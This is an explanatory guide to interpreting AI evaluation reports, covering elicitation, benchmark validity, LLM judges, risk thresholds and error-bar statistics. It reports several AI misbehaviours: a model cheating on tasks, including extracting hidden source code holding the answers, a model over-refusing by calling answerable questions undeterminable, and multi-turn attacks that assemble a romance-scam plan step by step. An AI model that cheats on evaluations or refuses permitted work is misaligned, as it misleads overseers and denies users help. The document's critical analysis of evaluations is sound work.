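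Prompts can also affect how a model behaves. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated in its ReAct harness, a simple program in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR believes the wording of a harness's prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate from one harness may not hold in another.

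### Reasoning effort, token budget and attempts

Most current models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. More reasoning usually helps with hard problems, though Fable 5's best result on the business simulation came below the maximum setting. The token budget matters most in long tasks, where a model that runs out of tokens halfway fails even if it was doing well. Readers often can't find these settings. According to TAIRC, 95.6% of records in the database behind *Evaluation Cards* omit the maximum number of tokens and 93.9% omit the temperature.

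Repeated attempts can raise a score dramatically. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1$, at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 65% of the time. But a reader can't work out a ten-attempt score from a single-attempt average. A model that averages 10% might have a 10% chance of solving each task, or it might always solve a tenth of the tasks and never solve the rest. In the second case, its ten-attempt score is still 10%.

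An attacker trying to break into a computer knows at once when an attempt has worked and can discard the failures, so the many-attempt score suits a claim about the risk of break-ins. A shop's customer waiting for news about a sofa sees only the first reply, so the single-attempt score is the relevant one for the shop, unless someone reliably picks the best of several drafts.

### Why a capability score is a lower bound

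Researchers call the work of drawing out a model's abilities *elicitation*. It includes rewriting prompts, fixing the harness, adding tools and sometimes giving the model extra training on similar tasks. Suppose $C$ is the set of all configurations that a user could build within some budget, and $s(c)$ is the model's true success rate in configuration $c$. The model's capability within that budget is the highest value of $s(c)$ over the whole set. Testers try only a smaller set $T$, and

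$$\max_{c \in T} s(c) \;\le\; \max_{c \in C} s(c)$$

A failure might mean that the model lacks the skill, that a tool crashed, or that the model refused. A real success is much harder to attribute to anything other than skill. More effort by the testers tends to narrow this difference in the strength of the evidence, but they can't be sure they have eliminated it.

The inequality applies to true success rates, so an observed score can still be too high. If testers try 30 configurations on a small test and report the best score, that score will partly reflect luck. Cheating can also inflate a score. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Counting runs that involved cheating as successes would credit the model with problems it had not solved.

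A test can also have too few hard tasks for a strong model. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Only five of METR's 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer, so the test could show that the model was strong but could barely measure how strong it was.

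Developers often use capability scores to argue that a model *can't* do something dangerous. That argument requires an upper limit on what the model can do, but a score is only a lower bound, so developers also need to estimate how much further effort would raise it. Suppose a developer's threshold for concern is 50%. A score of 30% offers little reassurance if testers reached it after two days with a basic harness. It is much more reassuring if specialists worked on the test for two months and the score improved little in the second month.

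### Judging the effort

To judge the effort behind an evaluation, a reader needs to know who did the work, how long they had and what access they got. METR (2026) clearly states that it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with access through an API (a connection for programs) over ten business days. METR calls the evaluation preliminary, which is consistent with the short time and small number of tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR lists access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one with restrictions removed), the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's guide to setting up its Codex harness. The raw reasoning helps testers see why a run failed, and the guide helps them avoid handicapping the model with poor software.

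A report should also state what the testers changed after they saw the model fail, and how the score changed as they increased the budget. If the score goes from 30% to 41% to 52% as the token budget doubles twice, nothing suggests that the model has reached its limit. If it goes from 50% to 52% and stays there, extra tokens have probably stopped helping in that harness, though a better harness might still raise the score.

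Readers can sometimes judge how hard a developer tried to get high scores on its safety tests by comparing how it ran them with how it ran the benchmarks it advertises. A company has a commercial reason to get the highest possible score on a coding benchmark and much less reason to do so on a test of weapons knowledge. If the launch post reports the best of several attempts at maximum effort with a custom harness, while the safety tests in the card used one attempt with default settings, the safety tests probably understate what the model can do.

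## Checking that a test measures what the report claims

Testers can run the right version of a model, with good tools and plenty of effort, and still measure something other than what the report claims. Readers can check this by comparing the claim with the test items (the questions or tasks) and the rule for marking them. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests starting with two questions that scientists ask about each other's papers: what did the experiment measure, and which claims does that support?

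Batalis describes a test that asks a model to find errors added to published laboratory protocols. A high score is not direct evidence that the model could help a user work out why a real experiment failed, because the protocol may be correct and the fault may lie elsewhere, such as in a contaminated chemical. The answer format matters too, since picking the capital of Laos from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane is easier than naming it unaided.

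### From the claim to the test items

In many published benchmarks, the test items are only weakly connected to the claim they are meant to support. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts recorded how each article defined the property it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its conclusions. Almost every article had a weakness in at least one of these areas.

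About 78% of the articles defined the property their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as is common for properties such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their items from data that was easy to get, which can distort a score in ways that are hard to notice. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on these questions doesn't predict how well it handles large numbers. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark measured what they claimed, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

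These percentages are approximate. When two people reviewed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it doesn't cover many of the tests in system cards.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks. Readers can also use them to judge a test in a report.

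| Recommendation | What to look for in a report |
|---|---|
| Define the property | A statement of what counts as the property and what the test leaves out |
| Measure only that property | Evidence that models don't fail over the answer format or missing background knowledge |
| Choose representative items | An account of how the testers picked the items, and from what range |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Scores on the old and new versions, side by side |
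| Prepare for contamination (test items in the training data) | Results on items that the testers kept secret |
| Use statistics to compare models | The number of items and a margin of error |
| Analyse the errors | The kinds of mistakes that cost the model marks |
| Justify the test | Reasons for thinking that this test bears on this claim |

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and judge it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. It is weaker evidence of the "logical reasoning" that its creators also mention, because the problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well. Models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that the original questions had leaked into their training data.

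### Estimating a property from several tests

When several benchmarks claim to measure the same property, researchers can estimate it from what their scores have in common. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compares three ways of doing this. Psychologists use *latent factor models*, which explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities. When researchers apply these to language models, the main hidden factor tends to reflect model size, because larger models do better at most things. Computer scientists use *observational scaling laws*, which compress benchmark scores into a few numbers that predict performance on other tasks. This method ignores measurement error, so a quirk of one benchmark, such as a wrong answer key, can affect the estimated ability.

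Kearns proposes a *structured capabilities model* that combines the two. In a simplified version with one ability, let $N_i$ be the size of model $i$, $\theta_i$ its hidden ability and $y_{ij}$ its score on benchmark $j$. Then

$$\theta_i = g(N_i) + u_i, \qquad y_{ij} = h_j(\theta_i) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $g$ and $h_j$ are curves that the researcher fits to the data. In the first equation, size affects ability, but $u_i$ leaves room for two models of the same size to differ. In the second, ability affects the score, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ absorbs measurement error.

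Kearns fitted all three models to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. The structured model fitted better than the latent factor model on measures that penalise complexity, and it predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law model. There would be good evidence that a new mathematics benchmark was valid if it tracked an ability that also explained other mathematics scores, and not just model size. But the method needs scores from many models of known size. Anthropic and several other developers don't publish the size of their models, so outsiders can't fully apply the method to the newest system cards.

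### Faulty items

A well-designed test can still contain tasks that a capable model can't pass. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems in which a model has to fix a bug and software tests check the fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the set (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

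These figures imply that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, are faulty. A model that fixed every bug but failed every faulty test would score about 84%. A model that scores well above that may have guessed details that the tests required but the problems didn't mention, or remembered the original fixes. The true share could be higher, because the audit covered only problems that models often failed. Tests that accept wrong solutions are more likely to be among the problems it didn't cover.

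FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had a similar fault. In June 2026 its maintainer, the research group Epoch AI, published a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier had 50 problems at launch and has 43 in the corrected version, so readers need to know which version each score comes from before comparing scores.

Impossible tasks can also make a dangerous skill look weaker than it is. Claude Mythos 5.2 completed 341 of the 869 tasks (39%) in ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Mowshowitz notes that not all of the tasks are solvable, so the model's success rate on the solvable ones is higher than 39%. If a third of the tasks were impossible, for example, it would be about 59%.

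### Scoring rules

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

In an invented example, a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30% if the testers count cheating as failure, 50% if they discard those runs, and 70% if they count cheating as success. Differences this large on the long tasks can change the time horizon substantially.

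When a report makes a claim about how much useful work a model can do, it should count cheating as failure, because the user doesn't get the work. Discarding the runs with cheating assumes that the model would otherwise have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes measures how often the model passes, whether or not it cheats. The two higher values, which come from discarding these runs or counting them as successes, are also less trustworthy because METR had very few tasks that long.

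### Graders

Developers often have another model judge whether replies are honest or harmful, because having people read hundreds of thousands of them would be too slow and expensive. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that such judges can favour longer replies, prefer models from their own company or miss harmful information. For instance, a judge may pass a reply because it contains a warning, even though harmful details follow.

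A judge's verdict can also depend on how many rules it has to apply at once. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a reply that told a user melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and advised them to "try it for a few weeks". Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the reply against only a rule prohibiting regulated advice, but found none when it checked the reply against OpenAI's whole code of conduct for its models, which contains that rule.

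Such inconsistencies almost always made the judge more lenient, and they became more common as the number of rules grew. Extra training and clearer rules helped, but telling the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably do so. A developer that checks replies against a long code in one pass may therefore report fewer violations than one that checks rule by rule, even if their models behave identically.

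A judge from the same family as the tested model may also share its blind spots. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude Opus 4.7 when it assessed that model's successor, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 summarised the new model's training transcripts and scored how well it followed Anthropic's written principles, and a version of Opus 4.7 took part in the automated audits. The two models come from the same training pipeline. If neither recognises a certain kind of omission as misleading, Opus 4.7 won't flag it when Opus 4.8 produces it.

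Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might inherit Opus 4.7's biases, and it tested whether the judge gave higher scores when told that the work was Claude's. That test can detect favouritism towards a name, but not a blind spot that the judge shares with the model it is scoring, which would affect the scores whether or not the judge was told whose work it was. Outside testers also assessed Opus 4.8, but they covered fewer scenarios. Rerunning the scoring with a judge from another company would be an easy additional check.

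The best way to check a judge is to have people grade a sample of the same replies. People also disagree with one another, so evaluators need to compare how often the judge agrees with people against how often people agree with each other. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for the difficult judgement of which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Experienced researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The paper kept 92 pairs on which the researchers were confident, and estimates that human researchers agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

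With two options, a coin toss would agree with the labels 50% of the time. To correct for this, let $p$ be the observed agreement and $k$ the number of options. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

gives 0.54 for people and 0.20 for Fable 5. The difference is much larger than 77 against 60 makes it look, although 92 pairs is a small sample. Judging research proposals is also unusually subjective, so a model that does poorly at it might still be good at spotting a false promise of a refund.

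Overall agreement can be misleading when bad replies are rare. If 3% of replies are harmful, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 97% of the time. Readers need to know the share $t$ of bad replies that the judge catches and the share $f$ of good replies that it wrongly flags. If the judge flags a share $r$ of all replies, the true share of bad ones is

$$\frac{r - f}{t - f}$$

If a judge flags 4% of replies, catching 40% of the bad ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the good ones, the true rate of bad replies is about 7.7%, nearly twice the flagged rate. To estimate the share of bad replies that the judge catches, people have to read a sample of the replies it passed as well as those it flagged. Each model in a comparison needs its own sample, because the judge may be better at catching one model's faults than another's.

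### Narrow proxies

Some tests have sound items and accurate graders but count something only loosely related to the claim. A common example in safety testing is refusals, which are easy to count. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says the purpose of a safety evaluation is to find out whether the model did the right thing for a given input. Refusing is often the wrong thing to do.

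A model that refused every question about suicide would score very well on a test that counts refusals, but it would not help a person in crisis. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's view that declining to engage with such a person "is, itself, a failure". Anthropic also recommends that models help with legitimate biology and cybersecurity requests while withholding operational details that could enable harm.

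Developers need to measure both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers seeking grants, also asks for both. Suppose model A refuses all of 100 harmful requests and 40 of 100 harmless ones, while model B refuses 97 of the harmful requests and 2 of the harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would rank A first, though B would serve most users better.

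A reader who looks only at a model's bias score can miss excessive caution. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 contains an example. On a standard test of social bias, the model's bias score stayed close to zero, but accuracy on questions with a clear answer had fallen over recent versions from 88% to 81% and then 72%. When Opus 4.8 got one of these questions wrong, it almost always replied that the answer could not be determined, even when the text stated it.

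Single-prompt tests are another narrow measure of safety, because people often obtain harmful information gradually. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they can reveal a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and respond to each answer, and failing the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Cisco's finding that single-prompt and multi-turn tests ranked leading models differently.

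A failure rate per conversation is not comparable with a failure rate per reply. If each reply independently has a 2% chance of being inappropriate, a conversation with ten replies has about an 18% chance of containing at least one inappropriate reply. Simulated users are also a proxy for real users, since a model playing a scammer may give up sooner than a real scammer or try different tricks.

Another limitation is that developers tend to test for problems they have already seen. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company often builds a fixed test after it finds a way a model fails. Such tests are good at showing whether a known problem has returned, but passing them all is much weaker evidence that a model has no new problems.

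### From a score to a risk verdict

Even when a test measures the right thing, the developer has to decide what the result means for safety. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind that decision. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain why their results indicated safety, even though the results often seemed to show strong capabilities. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and the fourth was close to its ceiling. OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, the company didn't say how it reached that conclusion or what results would have changed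 its mind.

Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 and biological weapons raises the same issue. The company's second biological and chemical threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace expertise that only a few world-leading specialists have. Anthropic had teams with relevant expertise use the model on demanding research scenarios, and graders scored the teams' reports.

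The passages of the card that Mowshowitz quotes contain evidence both for and against the model having reached CB-2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Most participants (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another) thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how novel its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

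Mowshowitz agrees with that conclusion but objects to the lack of a stated cut-off. A reader can't tell whether a feasibility score of 5 or an estimate of 30 working days would have been enough. He worries that the numbers will rise a little with each new model and Anthropic will keep concluding that they haven't risen enough, even after a model has become dangerous.

It is also reasonable to rely on expert judgement instead of a required score. No test directly measures whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, so a required score on any one test would be somewhat arbitrary. A score chosen a year in advance may also become useless when models reach the maximum, as they nearly have on ExploitBench, another hacking test. A faulty answer key could also wrongly place a model above or below the required score. Mowshowitz himself believes that Anthropic's process usually leads to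 good decisions, and admits that he doesn't know how to find the right cybersecurity threshold.

The drawback is that outsiders then have to trust the experts and the company that employs them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility and a "strong argument" as the basic design principle of Anthropic's current safety policy, which makes trust central to it. But a developer can set a threshold in advance without making the decision automatic. For example, it could commit to an outside review before release if any team's report scored 5 or more for feasibility. Experts would still make the decision, but they would have to explain it at a threshold set before they saw the results.

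For AI research, Anthropic did set a numerical threshold, a doubling of pace, but the number alone didn't determine whether the result crossed it. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When the analysts refitted their statistical model 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. The result falls short if the best estimate must reach 2, but it crosses the threshold if the company must be able to rule out a doubling. A developer therefore has to state both the threshold and how certain it needs to be.

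The wording of a threshold also matters. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met when the company either observes or expects the specified acceleration, so it could report the threshold as met in its stock-market filing even though it had concluded in the Mythos 5.2 card that the model itself had not caused a doubling. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* found that an earlier version of Anthropic's case, in its February 2026 risk report, overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

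Developers also change their thresholds, so "not crossed" can mean different things in two system cards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to its thresholds for AI research and novel weapons since the previous risk report. The weapons threshold used to cover models that could significantly help threat actors. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that the new version, which is about replacing world-leading specialists, is strictly harder to reach. That would mean a model that falls short of the new threshold could still have crossed the old one. He also points out that Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card.

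Sometimes a developer bases its verdict on a comparison with another model. Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because it judged the model did not exceed the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview. That reasoning works only if Mythos Preview is at least as capable in every respect that matters to the risk. Opus 4.8 did better on two chemical and biological tests, one of which involved getting past the screening of synthesis orders. Anthropic may have been right to give these results little weight, but the exceptions mean an overall comparison isn't enough.

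Showing that a model is slightly weaker than one its developer held back as too dangerous doesn't show that it is safe to release. Mowshowitz doesn't think Anthropic made this mistake with Opus 4.8, but he recommends watching for it.

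## Working out how uncertain a reported score is

Chance can move a score across a threshold or past a rival's. Few of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed give readers an estimate of how large this effect could be. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on its draft guidance for evaluators, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the news site Executive Gov. When a report has neither, a reader can often calculate them from the score and the number of questions.

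### The margin of error of one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of similar questions. Another sample would have produced a slightly different score, and the *standard error* is the typical size of that chance variation. If each answer is either right or wrong and a model scores $p$ on $n$ questions, then

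$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which here gives 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. If testers repeated the test many times with new questions drawn from the same larger set, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate on that set.

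| Number of questions | Margin at a score of 50% | Margin at 80% | Margin at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±7.8 points | ±4.3 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±3.5 points | ±1.9 points |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 points | ±1.8 points | ±1.0 point |

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with NIST's AI centre, has 600 questions, and the best models score about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The margin at that score is about 3.8 points, so a lead of one or two points would be weak evidence that a model is better at this kind of chemistry.

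The formula doesn't work for tests that give partial credit, where calculating the uncertainty requires the spread of the individual scores. It is also unreliable when a model gets almost everything right or almost everything wrong.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes two things a score can estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well the model does on the questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions. The margins in the table are for generalized accuracy, which is usually what a customer or regulator cares about. They are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed and only the model's randomness can change the score. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the results are too uncertain to tell which has the higher generalized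 accuracy.

### Related questions

The standard error formula assumes the questions are independent. Many tests break this assumption, for example by asking ten questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get several wrong, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. If the questions come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between scores within a group, then

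$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the 500 questions come in 50 groups of 10 and $\rho$ is 0.3. The design effect is 3.7, so the test gives about as much information as 135 independent questions. The margin at a score of 80% grows from 3.5 points to 6.7.

Miller gives a more exact formula, which requires the score on every question, and applies it to results from Anthropic's models. On MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the corrected standard error was 1.88 times the simple one. That implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on versions of the same problem. On the reading test DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction tripled the standard error, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions.

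Reports rarely give the correlation $\rho$, but a reader who knows the number of groups can try several values. For example, 500 questions in 50 groups of 10 provide as much information as about 263 independent questions if $\rho$ is 0.1, and as much as 50 if $\rho$ is 1.

### Comparing two models

Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 independent questions. A gets 400 right (80%) and B gets 380 right (76%). The 95% interval is 76.5% to 83.5% for A and 72.3% to 79.7% for B. Because these intervals overlap, a reader might conclude that the test can't distinguish between the models.

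Checking for overlap is too strict, even when two models answer different questions. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

This comes to 2.6 points, so a lead of 5.1 points would be enough. But the two intervals stop overlapping only when the lead exceeds about 7 points. A's lead of 4 points is too small by either test.

However, the models answered the same questions, and that allows a sharper comparison. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to show which is better. Say both are right on 347 questions and both are wrong on 67. Of the other 86, A alone is right on $a = 53$ and B alone is right on $b = 33$. The standard error of the paired difference is

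$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a + b - \frac{(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

This is 1.8 points, which gives a margin of 3.6 points. The 4-point lead is now larger than its margin, so it probably reflects a real difference between the models.

A reader can't do this calculation from two percentages alone. Miller recommends that developers publish the paired standard error and the correlation $r$ between the two models' scores. With $r$, the reader can calculate the paired standard error by subtracting $2r\,SE_A\,SE_B$ under the square root in the formula for independent scores. In this example $r$ is about 0.5.

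Miller also calculates that, with the same correlation and no randomness in the answers, a test needs about 970 questions to detect a true difference of 3 points four times out of five. A hundred questions are too few to tell which of two similar models is better.

### Repeated runs

Some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions and some from the model's inconsistency on each one. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces only the second part. In one of Miller's examples, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. Repeats alone cannot cut the variance there by more than two thirds.

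Inconsistency is a particular problem for *agents*, models that work through a task in many steps with tools. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. In one harness, Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4% to 26.4%, so two people who each ran it once could have reported scores five points apart.

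Small differences early in a run can have large effects later. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task.

Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next token, did not remove the variation. Using zero can also change what the test measures. In the same harness, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller advises evaluators not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise.

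If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points, then detecting a true difference of $\delta$ points four times out of five takes roughly

$$16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each agent. The median $\sigma$ that Bjarnason and colleagues measured was 1.5 points. At that level, a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent and a 1-point improvement takes 36. A claim of a 2-point gain from one run each is therefore very weak. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a later study of coding agents, adopts the recommendation to plan the number of runs this way. The right $\sigma$ depends on the test, though, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises evaluators to measure their own rather than borrow the range from SWE-bench Verified.

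Running a model more times on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty from variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. For DeepSWE-preview's 31.4%, the formula for a single score gives a standard error of 2.1 points. The ten runs had a standard deviation of only 1.0 point, so most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks. Even if the researchers had averaged a thousand runs on the same 500 tasks, the margin of error for a claim about how well the model fixes other bugs would still have been about 3.6 points.

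### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, pass^k is $p^k$. At $p = 0.8$ and $k = 5$, that is only about a third.

When testers have run a task $m$ times with $c$ successes, they can estimate both from those runs:

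$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

They then average each figure over all tasks. For a task with 6 successes in 10 runs, the estimated chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is 87%, and the chance that both succeed is 33%.

In its other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 88% at least once and about 0.5% all five times. The actual figures are much closer together because the model solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

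Two sets of questions with the same average score can also differ in how consistently models answer them from one attempt to the next. In NIST's analysis, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid, but they were more consistent on the table problems. The models would therefore better suit a user who needs the right answer every time on the table problems, while retries would help more on the logical arguments.

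The furniture shop needs something closer to pass^k. If a customer writes five times about the same late sofa, one false delivery date among the five replies is enough to cause trouble. A launch post that gives only pass@5 doesn't show this risk, because a model can get a high pass@5 while failing four out of five attempts.

### A few long tasks

Differences in a model's score between runs largely average out over hundreds of tasks, but they can dominate the result of a test with only a few. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in its first run and 0.10 in its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 in its first two runs and 0.70 in its third. A report of a single run could therefore have ranked either model first on this task.

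For example, in one test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a model attacks a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

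The success rate had doubled, but ten attempts per version are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65% for the older version and from 26% to 88% for the newer one. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. The two versions together succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. If someone dealt those 20 results at random into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time ($p \approx 0.37$). Researchers usually want this figure below 5% before they call a difference significant.

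A $p$ of 0.37 doesn't show that the two versions are equally good. If their true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The newer version also completed a second range, which the older one had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI describes the newer version's cyber results as stronger overall. Those results are better evidence of improvement than the change from 3 to 6.

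Testers can learn more from a few expensive attempts by recording partial progress. AISI also reported that the older version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. If a report gives the number of steps completed in each attempt, readers can compare two models far more precisely than with a count of complete successes.

More attempts on one range would still provide little evidence about other networks. AISI's estimates of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete have a similar limit, because only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more. AISI calculated the uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, drawing tasks and runs at random from its own results 1,000 times and recalculating the estimate each time. Mythos Preview had completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the data could not show how long a task had to be before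 the model would start to fail, and the upper end of its interval was very high.

### Failures that never appeared

If a model never misbehaves in testing, the standard error formula gives a margin of zero, which is clearly wrong. A reader can instead look for the highest failure rate that would still leave a reasonable chance of seeing no failures. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

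$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When a test finds no failures, the *rule of three* puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate at about three divided by the number of trials. A result of no failures in 1,000 trials is therefore still compatible with a rate of about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. To support a claim that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 uses, a developer would need about 300,000 trials without one.

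The furniture shop can use the same rule. If the assistant is tested on 300 emails that the records can't answer and never invents a reply, it could still invent replies to 1% of such emails in the long run. If the shop gets 200 of them a week, that would be two invented replies a week.

Related trials weaken the bound, just as related questions widen the margin of error. Suppose the 1,000 trials are 100 rewordings of each of ten scenarios. If rewording a scenario barely changes what the model does, the developer has in effect run only ten trials, and the true failure rate across scenarios could be as high as 26%. Readers therefore need to know the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of trials.

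### The best of several settings

When testers try several settings and report the highest score, a reader can estimate how much luck adds to it. Suppose ten settings are equally good and each is run once, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which was typical in the SWE-bench Verified study. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 2.3 points above the true score. That is as large as many improvements developers announce, and an ordinary margin of error around the highest score doesn't correct for it.

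The same bias appears if testers run one setting ten times and report the best run. This makes it unfair to compare that score with another model's score from a single run.

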